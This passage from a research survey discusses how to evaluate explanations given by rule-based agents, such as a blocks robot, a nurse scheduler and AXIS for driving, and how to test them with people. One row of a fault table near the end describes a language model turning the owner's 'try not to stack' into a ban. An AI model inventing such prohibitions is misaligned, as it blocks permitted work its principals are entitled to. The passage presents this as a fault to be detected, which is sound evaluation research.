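Such a justification is arguably faithful because it reports the grounds for a conclusion. It cites rules the solver had to satisfy, and the definition of an answer set excludes any conclusion without such grounds. Pontelli and colleagues also argue that a record of the search would be a worse explanation, because it would include failed attempts and mix the work on one conclusion with the work on others. In their example, one rule derives s from r and another derives s from t. Since t is a fact and r is false, someone who asks about s needs only the second rule, even if the solver tried the first.

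The argument against is that a justification does not report how the solver reached its conclusion. If two rules support a conclusion, the solver may have used one while the explainer cites the other. The solver's process is also sometimes more informative than the justification. At step 0 of the blocks plan, a solver can establish that the robot must pick up the blue block by ruling out every other action, because the robot has nothing to put down and can't lift a covered block. A justification of the same action only traces it back to the choice rule. If two plans are equally good, only the search can explain why the solver returned one rather than the other.

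Pontelli and colleagues also define on-line justifications, which a programmer can request while the solver is still running, for example when it is about to make a conclusion both true and false. They built these into the SMODELS solver. On-line justifications help a programmer find out why a program has no answer set, but they depend on how the particular solver searches.

An off-line justification is therefore faithful to what supports the action, but not to how the solver selected it. The robot can truthfully answer that its rules and beliefs support putting the blue block on the table. If another place would have been just as good, it should add that the choice between the two was arbitrary.

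### Scoring an answer against a reference

A common test compares the statements in an explanation with a reference set that somebody has prepared. If C is the set of statements the agent cites and R is the reference set, then

precision = |C ∩ R| / |C|

recall = |C ∩ R| / |R|.

Precision falls when the agent cites something that isn't in the reference, and recall falls when it omits something that is.

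Suppose someone asks why the robot picked up the blue block at step 0. The reference has two statements: that the orange block was below the blue one, and that the robot had to pick up the orange block. Here are the scores for four possible answers:

| What the robot cites | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| It had to pick up the orange block | 1 | 1/2 |
| It had to pick up the orange block; the orange block was below the blue one; its hand was empty | 2/3 | 1 |
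| It had to pick up the orange block; the orange block was below the blue one; the orange block is fragile | 2/3 | 1 |
| It had to pick up the orange block; the blue block was on the orange one | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The scores measure how closely an answer agrees with the reference, not whether it is true. The middle two answers have the same scores, although one adds a true detail and the other an invented one. The last answer scores badly only because it uses "on" where the reference uses "below".

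Mota and Sridharan used this test in their experiments with missing rules. They created 20 arrangements of five to seven real objects and 20 simulated scenes with seven to nine. They chose five goals for each, which gave 100 plans of each kind, and asked four questions about every plan. The robot had to describe the plan, justify a randomly chosen action, explain why it had not done a slightly different action, and justify a related belief. It answered once without the missing rules and once with the rules it had learned to replace them. Each cell gives precision, then recall:

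| Question | Real scenes, without | Real scenes, with | Simulated scenes, without | Simulated scenes, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What was the plan? | 75%, 63% | 100%, 100% | 72%, 59% | 100%, 100% |
| Why this action? | 72%, 65% | 94%, 94% | 66%, 59% | 95%, 95% |
| Why not that action? | 100%, 69% | 96%, 100% | 87%, 63% | 95%, 100% |
| Why this belief? | 96%, 96% | 100%, 100% | 95%, 91% | 100%, 100% |

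The results show that the learned rules made the answers much closer to the reference, but they are weaker evidence about faithfulness. To describe its plan, the robot only has to list the actions in its answer set, which it can do perfectly even if the plan is bad. Yet without the missing rules, it gave only 63% of the expected statements for real scenes (first row). The most likely explanation is that the reference described the plan the robot should have made. If so, a robot that accurately reported a bad plan lost marks because the plan was bad, and the scores combine errors in explaining with errors in the robot's knowledge of the world.

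The reference answers relied partly on an automatic selection of relevant statements. If the selection used the same rules as the robot, a mistake in those rules could appear in both the answer and the reference, and the test would not detect it. Recall was 94% for questions about actions, so some expected statements were missing, in addition to the unnecessary statements that Mota and Sridharan cite as the cause of the remaining errors.

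### Several correct answers to one question

Using a single reference also means assuming that only one explanation is correct. Fandinno and Schulz compare several methods on a four-line program. In everyday terms, a robot uses the table if there is room and it isn't using a tray. It uses a tray if it has fetched one, and it fetches one if it isn't using the table. There is room on the table. In one of the program's two answer sets, the robot uses the table.

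A method based on causal graphs gives one reason for this, that there was room. An off-line justification adds the assumption that the robot was not using a tray. The argument-based method LABAS also explains that the robot was using the table, so it was not using a tray. All three explanations are correct. But the off-line justification has a precision of 1/2 when the causal graph is the reference, and the causal graph has a recall of 1/2 when the off-line justification is the reference.

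Even one method can give several correct answers. Cabalar and Muñiz describe a light that is on if someone has flipped the switch and nothing abnormal has happened. A blown fuse, a broken bulb, or a blackout without a generator would be abnormal. Their method gives only the switch as the reason. A method that also explains what did not happen gives two explanations. Both mention that the fuse and bulb are fine, but one adds that there is no blackout, while the other adds that nothing rules out a generator, even though there isn't one. The first is more natural, but both explain why there was no blackout without a generator. Trieu and colleagues found that the choice of assumptions can also lead to several correct answers.

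A fairer test would compare an answer with every correct explanation and use the best match. Since xclingo's method is complete, it could list them all, but one answer set may have over a million explanations. It is easier to check the explanation directly. For a support graph, a program can confirm that each cited rule exists, that its conditions are true in the answer set, and that the graph contains no cycle. This check shows that the explanation follows from the program, and it needs no reference answer. It does not test whether the explanation includes the right details for the listener, which precision and recall do not separate from correctness.

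### Changing a cited reason

An intervention test changes something the explanation cites and checks whether the decision changes. If we delete the rule about covered blocks and ask for the shortest plan, the robot picks up the orange block straight away, so its original plan did depend on that rule. An engineer can also make the change on the real robot. If its arm still reaches for the blue block, something other than the program is controlling it, which we couldn't discover by comparing the explanation with the program alone.

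The result can be misleading in either direction:

- **Redundant reasons.** When Mota and Sridharan's robot could not pick up a purple cube, the cube was covered and the robot's hand was full. Removing either reason changes nothing, although both are correct.
- **Ties.** Deleting an irrelevant rule may change the order of the solver's search, so that it returns a different plan that is just as good. The tester should check whether the original action still belongs to any of the best plans.
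- **Background conditions.** The plan would also change if the gripper were broken, but a working gripper is rarely a useful reason to give.
- **Connected facts.** Deleting "the blue block is on the orange one" leaves the blue block nowhere. The tester has to put it somewhere else, and the new position may affect the plan too.

For some programs, an algorithm can work out in advance which changes should matter. Fandinno and Schulz describe a method called why-not provenance, which lists the rules and facts that someone would have to keep, remove or add for a conclusion to hold. In one example, p is true unless q is, r is true unless p is, and s is true unless r is. The method finds that s stays true as long as the first and last rules remain and nobody adds q or r as a fact, whatever else changes. A tester could change the program in these ways and compare the results with the prediction.

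The method, however, considers the whole program rather than a single answer set. For the rules p ← not q and q ← not p, it returns only changes that would force the choice of p, although p is already true in one of the answer sets. It is therefore poorly suited to explaining a plan that depends on a choice.

### Predicting what the agent will do

A false explanation can help someone predict an agent's behaviour, just as one that gives the agent's real reasons should. Suppose a bystander hears that the blocks robot is putting the blue block away. The bystander correctly predicts that the robot will put the block on the table next, and learns that the explanation was wrong only when the robot reaches for the orange block at step 2. A better test is to ask what the robot would do if the blue block were already on the table. A robot that was putting the blue block away would do nothing, while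 one that needed the orange block would pick it up.

Gyevnár and colleagues included prediction in their evaluation of AXIS, a system in which a language model runs altered driving scenes in a simulator. The evaluation used 22 questions across ten scenarios. All the vehicles behave rationally in five scenarios, one behaves irrationally in two, and one is hidden from view in three. For comparison, each of the five language models also answered from a description of the scene, without the simulator.

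Another language model, Claude 3.5, acted as the evaluator. It rated each explanation's correctness from 1 to 5 by comparing it with an expert's description of the scenario. It also used the explanation to pick the vehicle's goal and next manoeuvre from four options each. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for the model alone and the second is for the same model with AXIS:

| Model | Perceived correctness | Goals predicted | Next actions predicted |
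|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00, 3.23 | 59%, 73% | 59%, 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64, 3.18 | 50%, 73% | 59%, 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14, 3.59 | 45%, 64% | 27%, 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59, 4.23 | 55%, 68% | 59%, 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73, 4.00 | 50%, 50% | 59%, 50% |

Gyevnár and colleagues report that AXIS improved perceived correctness by at least 7.7% for all five models and goal prediction by at least 23% for four, both in relative terms. The 7.7% is GPT-4.1's increase from 3.00 to 3.23, with standard errors of 0.27 and 0.34 respectively. The 23% is also from GPT-4.1, an increase from 13 to 16 correct goals out of 22.

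The evaluator correctly predicted 56% of goals and 53% of actions without any explanation. Llama's explanations without AXIS reduced the evaluator's accuracy on actions to 27%, so a bad explanation can be worse than none. DeepSeek-R1's explanations with AXIS had the second-highest correctness score, yet the evaluator's predictions were slightly worse with them than with no explanation. Gyevnár and colleagues suggest that the stronger reasoning models confused the evaluator by listing too many causes.

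The comparison also favours AXIS. AXIS produces an explanation after each round of simulation, and the published scores come from the best round, which the researchers chose using the evaluator's ratings of correctness and preference. The models alone had one attempt per question. If the ratings vary by chance, the best of several attempts will usually beat a single attempt even when the method adds nothing.

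A preprint of the paper by Gyevnár and colleagues also gives averages over all rounds. On these averages, AXIS raised perceived correctness in 22 of the 35 model-scenario combinations for the first seven scenarios and lowered it in 13. The averages are somewhat unfair to AXIS because they include early rounds, when the model had run few simulations. Still, they suggest a real but less consistent improvement.

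### A language model as the evaluator

Using a language model as the evaluator made it practical to score hundreds of explanations, and no model scored its own. But the evaluator's judgements have several weaknesses.

Its correctness ratings depend on one expert description per scenario. In the first scenario, vehicle 0 moves into the right-hand lane because it has to turn right, and one question asks why it moved right. The description in the preprint gives the correct reason but states that the vehicle moved left. An evaluator that followed this description closely would mark down an accurate explanation.

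The evaluator also rated how satisfying, detailed, complete and trustworthy each explanation seemed. AXIS raised these ratings for two models and lowered them for three. Gyevnár and colleagues read the evaluator's reasoning and found that it often gave low scores because an explanation lacked exact times or distances. People may find such details unnecessary, and the prompts had told the models not to include raw data about the vehicles' states and actions.

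Unlike a passenger, the evaluator in the prediction test received the vehicles' positions and speeds along with the explanation, so it could have predicted a manoeuvre from those numbers while ignoring the explanation. The researchers also used correctness ratings from three of the ten scenarios to decide what information to give the models, and then kept those scenarios in the final test. The settings may therefore suit this evaluator better than another.

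Most importantly for faithfulness, the evaluator never compared an explanation with the calculations that made the vehicle change lanes. The expert's description is a well-informed account of the vehicle's reasons, but a fluent explanation could match it and still be wrong about the planner. A program could check some explanations in the simulator without an evaluator. If an explanation gives vehicle 1 as the cause of vehicle 0's lane change, the program can remove vehicle 1 and see whether vehicle 0 stays in its lane. This test can't show whether a passenger would understand the explanation or know when to distrust the car. Gyevnár and colleagues recommend running a study with people and comparing its results with the evaluator's scores.

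## Whether explanations help the people who receive them

A faithful explanation can still fail the person who receives it. Suppose the blocks robot answers truthfully that it lifted the blue block to get at the orange one. A bystander might like this answer but still be unable to predict the robot's next move. Another might understand it well, and then trust the robot even when its camera is wrong. Researchers need different questions to measure these outcomes:

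| What to measure | Sample question |
|---|---|
| Preference | Which of these two explanations do you prefer? |
| Perceived understanding | Do you understand how the robot made this decision? |
| Tested understanding | What would the robot do if the blue block were already on the table? |
| Trust | Do you trust the robot? |
| Appropriate trust | The robot is about to lift the blue block. Will you let it? (The researcher asks this about good and bad decisions.) |

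Preference, perceived understanding and trust are easy to measure because people only have to report what they like or feel. Testing whether people actually understand requires questions with right answers. In Saribatur and colleagues' experiment, for example, people had to classify new flowers and cacti.

Appropriate trust is the hardest to measure because the test must include cases where the agent is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. People rely on an agent appropriately if they can tell its good advice from its bad advice and act accordingly. Someone who approves everything the agent does never under-relies on it, but over-relies whenever the agent makes a mistake.

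### How often researchers test with people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large research database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Of these, 253 mentioned some form of human evaluation in the title or abstract, and only 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, included a study with people.

The true share is probably higher, because the search looked for phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but not "user study", and so could miss papers that use only that term. Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold undercount would raise the figure to only 7%. Smaller surveys that they cite found higher rates, about one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences and 8 of 25 papers on explaining reinforcement learning. By all of these counts, most methods are published without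 being tested on their intended users.

Some of the existing tests are weak. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts. Many asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable, or had them compare its explanation with an obviously worse one, such as one with grammatical mistakes.

### A pancake robot and a rescue drone

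The method for shortening the explanations of BDI agents is one of the few in this field that has had a substantial test with people. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* describes an online experiment in which Winikoff randomly assigned participants to receive full explanations, contrastive explanations, or no explanations.

All participants read about two systems, a robot that makes pancakes and a drone that helps with search and rescue, in three scenarios each. In one scenario, the robot has no mixer and mixes the ingredients by hand. The full explanation is that its goals are to make pancake mix and to make pancakes, and that it has no mixer. The contrastive explanation is only that it has no mixer.

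After each scenario, participants rated their trust in the system and said whether it had done what it should. Those who had received an explanation also rated its quality, its level of detail and their own understanding. A longer questionnaire about trust followed the third scenario for each system. At the end, all three groups saw the full and contrastive explanations for every scenario and chose between them.

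Winikoff received 161 responses. He removed 30 people who had failed at least one attention check, such as a question about whether autonomous systems should be made out of cheese, and 27 whose answers about trust were inconsistent. This left 104 people, or about 35 in each group. He had nine hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| People prefer contrastive explanations to full ones | True in two scenarios; people preferred full explanations in two others, and there was no significant preference in the last two |
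| They rate contrastive explanations as higher in quality | No significant difference |
| They more often find the level of detail about right | No significant difference |
| Contrastive explanations produce more trust than full ones | Yes, for the robot (p = 0.009) and the drone (p = 0.042) |
| They make people feel that they understand the system better | In one scenario of six (p = 0.041) |
| They make people more confident that the system acted correctly | In two scenarios of six (p = 0.005 and p = 0.040) |
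| Either type of explanation produces more trust than none | No significant difference |
| Either type makes people more confident that the system acted correctly than no explanation does | No; in two scenarios, people with full explanations were less confident (p = 0.010 and p = 0.012) |
| Trust in each system is moderately correlated with trust in technology generally | Yes, for the robot (ρ = 0.52) and, less strongly, the drone (ρ = 0.38) |

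The differences in trust were modest. These are the median scores on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Group | Pancake robot | Rescue drone |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive explanations | 3.5 | 3.67 |
| Full explanations | 3.0 or 3.17 | 3.17 or 3.0 |
| No explanations | 3.33 | 3.5 |

The full explanations have two possible values because the paper lists their medians in one order when comparing them with contrastive explanations and in the opposite order when comparing them with no explanations. The published version has the same discrepancy. In either order, median trust was lower with full explanations than with none. Contrastive explanations scored slightly higher than none, but neither difference was statistically significant. The experiment supports the claim that contrastive explanations produce more trust than full ones, but not that they produce more trust than no explanation.

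Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations reduce trust. He also attributes people's preference for full explanations in some scenarios to the choice of foil. In one scenario, the robot flips a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation is that it has a spatula. The foil is tossing the pancake in the air, so the explanation leaves out that the first side is ready. Anyone wondering why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment would want to know this.

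The foil in the other scenario was stranger. The drone has agreed to guide a rescuer, but its battery is low and it flies towards a charging station. Its contrastive explanation is that it flew there instead of charging because it was not at the station. Most people would rather ask why it went to charge instead of guiding the rescuer. The answer is the low battery, which appeared only in the full explanation. People may have been rejecting a badly chosen foil rather than contrastive explanations in general.

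### Trust in systems that made no mistakes

Both systems behaved properly throughout the experiment, so more trust was a good result, but the experiment can't show whether people would notice a bad decision. Suppose the robot had mixed the batter by hand even though a mixer stood beside it. The explanation "I do not have a mixer" would have exposed the mistake to anyone who could see the kitchen, and so should have lowered their trust. An explanation that raised trust even then would be persuasive but wouldn't help people judge the robot's decisions.

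The experiment's explanations did include one accidental mistake. In two scenarios the drone's task is to deliver supplies, but the full explanations printed in the paper's supplement say it is to guide a rescuer. The contrastive explanations avoided the error because they left out the task. Anyone who noticed the mistake had a reason to trust the drone less, which may account for part of the drone's difference in trust. Yet people did not rate these full explanations significantly lower in quality than the contrastive ones, and many of them may have read a false reason without noticing.

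Quality ratings could easily miss such an error because they record impressions. Winikoff's participants rated statements such as "I understand how the autonomous system made this decision", but they did not have to predict what the robot would do in a new situation. Someone who reads that the robot has no mixer may feel sure they understand its decision without knowing whether it would have used a mixer if it had one.

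Another weakness is that Winikoff removed 27 people because their answers to a single question about trust differed too much from their answers to a longer questionnaire. The questionnaire also covers whether the system is predictable and whether it could outperform a novice, and a careful person might trust a robot without agreeing with either. Trust was also one of the outcomes he was comparing, so if one type of explanation made people's answers less consistent, removing those people could have created or hidden a difference between the groups. Repeating the analysis with all 131 people who passed the attention checks would show how much the exclusions matter.

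Finally, the nine hypotheses required 42 main statistical tests. With a threshold of 0.05, about two of these would come out significant by chance even if explanations had no effect at all. Thirteen did, so chance is unlikely to account for everything, but some results are much firmer than others. A simple safeguard, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of related tests:

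- For the six tests of preference, the threshold falls to about 0.008, and all four significant results survive.
- For the two tests of trust in contrastive and full explanations, it falls to 0.025. The result for the robot survives, and the one for the drone does not.
- For the six tests of whether explanations affect confidence in the system's correctness, compared with none, it falls to about 0.008. Neither of the two negative results for full explanations survives.

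The best-supported finding is therefore that people's preferences depend on the scenario. The finding that full explanations can do harm is not yet well established, but it is worth testing again.

### Twelve readers of a nurse schedule

Merhout and Inclezan ran a much smaller survey on their explanations of the nurse schedule. Twelve people read the ones about Zelda's Saturday off and Howard's shift, and answered three questions about each:

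| Question | Zelda's day off | Howard's shift |
|---|---|---|
| Does this explanation make sense? | 9 yes, 2 after rereading, 1 no | 9 yes, 3 after rereading, 0 no |
| How well do you understand it, from 1 to 5? | Seven 5s, four 4s, one 2 | Five 5s, five 4s, two 3s |
| Did it provide enough information? | 8 the right amount, 3 too little, 1 too much | 7 the right amount, 5 too little, 0 too much |

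The survey suggests that the sentences, which a program assembled from rules, are readable. But it included only 12 people, so a single answer changes a percentage by more than eight points. It also didn't compare the explanations with a different explanation or with none, so it doesn't establish whether they improved anyone's understanding.

The answers about Howard also show why a study should test what readers understood as well as ask whether an explanation made sense to them. The solver had never established that putting him on the day shift must break a policy, yet all 12 readers thought the explanation made sense, some after rereading it. One reader objected to the note that other schedules might violate different policies, and wanted the explanation to include all the reasons. A question such as "Could Howard have worked that shift without breaking any policy?" would have tested whether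 readers came away with a false belief, because the correct answer was that the solver hadn't determined this.

### Assigning blame and following advice

In *Towards Accountability*, Omeiza, Webb and colleagues asked 101 people to consider different types of explanation for what self-driving cars had done. The researchers concluded that causal explanations, especially contrastive ones, can improve accountability. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* reports that people in that study who received contrastive explanations understood the car no better than those who received plain "why" explanations, but were significantly better at deciding who was accountable for a collision or near miss.

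A study that measured only understanding would have missed this benefit. Omeiza and colleagues also found that the type of explanation matters mostly in emergencies and collisions. If the same is true of other agents, experiments in which a robot makes pancakes and nothing goes wrong may underestimate how much a good explanation can help.

*Evaluating Cognitive and Affective Intelligent Agent Explanations in a Long-Term Health-Support Application* (Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues, 2019) studied how people behaved. For two and a half to three months, children aged 6 to 14 with type 1 diabetes used an app with a virtual robot that quizzed them, gave them tips and suggested tasks such as watching a video about diabetes. In his thesis on the project, *Explaining Robot Behaviour*, Kaptein (2020) reports that there were 48 children. Each child alternated between explanations based on the robot's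 beliefs and goals, explanations that used emotions, and no explanations. An emotional explanation might be that the robot would be happy if the child learned to recognise low blood sugar.

The children followed the robot's suggestions more often when it gave no explanation. The researchers found no effect on their other measures, which included how long children kept playing the quiz and how often they asked for explanations. Winikoff reports that the researchers guessed children were less inclined to follow a suggestion when they already knew the information in its explanation.

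Whether this result is bad depends on the suggestions. The explanations did harm if watching the video would have helped the child, but gave the child a good reason to skip it if they already knew what was in it. The researchers only counted how many suggestions the children followed, so the results can't distinguish these cases. Still, the experiment is better evidence about daily use than a survey, because the children were using the app for their own illness and had months to get used to the robot.

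### When people accept bad advice

Research on AI advisers has done more to measure whether people can tell good advice from bad. Most of these advisers are not rule-based agents, but their users face much the same problem of deciding when to believe an explanation.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment with an adviser that was right on 75% of trials. The researchers counted a decision as appropriate if the participant followed correct advice or overrode incorrect advice. Participants decided appropriately on 61.8% of trials when they saw only the advice, and on 63.9% when they also saw an explanation. Those who saw explanations followed the adviser more often, which raises this score when the adviser is usually right, but they were no better at telling when it was wrong.

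A little algebra shows how this can happen. Suppose an adviser is right with probability a, and a person follows its advice with probability q whether or not it is right. The chance of an appropriate decision is

R = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q).

With a = 0.75, this simplifies to R = 0.25 + 0.5q. If an explanation persuades people to follow 70% of the advice instead of 60%, R rises from 0.55 to 0.60, even though they can't distinguish good advice from bad. If the adviser were usually wrong, the same explanation would make their decisions worse.

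Across all versions of the experiment, participants overrode the adviser on 30.5% of trials, made up of 20.8% on which it was right and 9.7% on which it was wrong. They therefore rejected about 28% of the correct advice and accepted about 61% of the incorrect advice. About 64% of their decisions were right, compared with the 75% they would have got right by always following the adviser. Participants relied too little on correct advice and too much on incorrect advice, and neither problem would have been visible in an average trust score.

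*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which explanations increased trust in correct and incorrect suggestions alike. Links to sources had a more balanced effect and discouraged people from accepting incorrect suggestions. The paper also cites research showing that explanations reduce blind acceptance only if they make checking the advice easier, or more worthwhile, than trusting it.

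By this standard, some explanations from rules are much better than others. A listener can easily check "The blue block is on the orange one" by looking at the table, but has no way to check "I prefer my own card to a colleague's." A nurse would have to solve the scheduling problem to verify that every possible schedule breaks a policy. An agent could help by attaching its evidence, such as the camera image a belief is based on or the alternative schedule with the violation marked.

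A designer can also try to change how people use the advice. *Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes methods that encourage people to weigh the evidence themselves from methods that help them judge the system's reliability, for example by showing how certain it is. Interfaces that force people to think before accepting advice are in the first group. They can reduce over-reliance, but *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* notes that they often make a system less pleasant to use.

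### A better experiment

An experiment that tested appropriate trust would need an agent that sometimes fails. In *A Transparency Paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) do this with self-driving cars, studying the effects of both a car's perception errors and the level of detail in its explanations. In a related lab study in his thesis, *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, Omeiza (2022) had 39 people ride in a physical driving simulator while he varied how accurately the car recognised its surroundings.

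The blocks robot could fail in several ways, and a faithful explanation would not expose all of them equally well:

| Fault | What the robot explains | What could alert the listener |
|---|---|---|
| The camera mistakes a blue block behind the orange one for a block on top of it | "The blue block is on the orange one" | The listener can see that it isn't |
| A language model has turned "try not to stack" into a ban | "I can't pick up the orange block, because stacking is forbidden" | The owner never forbade stacking |
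| The rule about covered blocks is missing | "I am picking up the orange block because you asked for it" | Nothing in the explanation; the listener has to notice that it omits the blue block |
| The gripper slips, but the explainer reports the plan | "I put the blue block down to free my hand" | The listener saw it fall |

Researchers could mix decisions that have these faults with good decisions to find out which faults explanations help people catch. The missing rule is likely to be the hardest to catch, because the explanation sounds sensible and contains no false statements.

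Participants should also have a real task. They might supervise the robot by approving or stopping each action before it happens, earning a bonus for each finished arrangement and losing money for each broken block. This would give them a reason to check explanations without spending too long on them. The main results would be the share of good actions they approved and the share of bad actions they stopped. Reporting these separately would prevent a rise in blind acceptance from being mistaken for better judgement. The time they took matters too, since an explanation that helps them catch one more fault but doubles their work may not be worthwhile.

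An experiment would need several groups to find out what causes any benefit. One should receive no explanation, as in Winikoff's experiment. Another could receive true but irrelevant statements of the same length, such as what colour the table is, to show whether people are reacting to the reasons or just to having text to read. A third, given fluent but false reasons, would show how easily an unfaithful explanation could mislead people. Letting participants choose their own foils would avoid the problem with the spatula.

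The experiment should last for weeks, with the same people using the robot repeatedly. Kaptein points out that long-term use involves more repetition and that the novelty of a robot wears off. An explanation that is useful on the first day may go unread by the twentieth. But people who see many explanations may learn what the robot can't do and start to predict its mistakes, which a single session would not reveal.

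Choosing how often faults should occur is harder. If one action in four is bad, a few dozen people provide enough data, but they soon learn to be suspicious. A robot in a real home might make a serious mistake once in a thousand actions, and its owner would have little reason to keep checking. An experiment with frequent faults would probably overestimate how many mistakes people catch in ordinary use. Making the faults rarer towards the end would give some idea of how quickly participants' attention fades.
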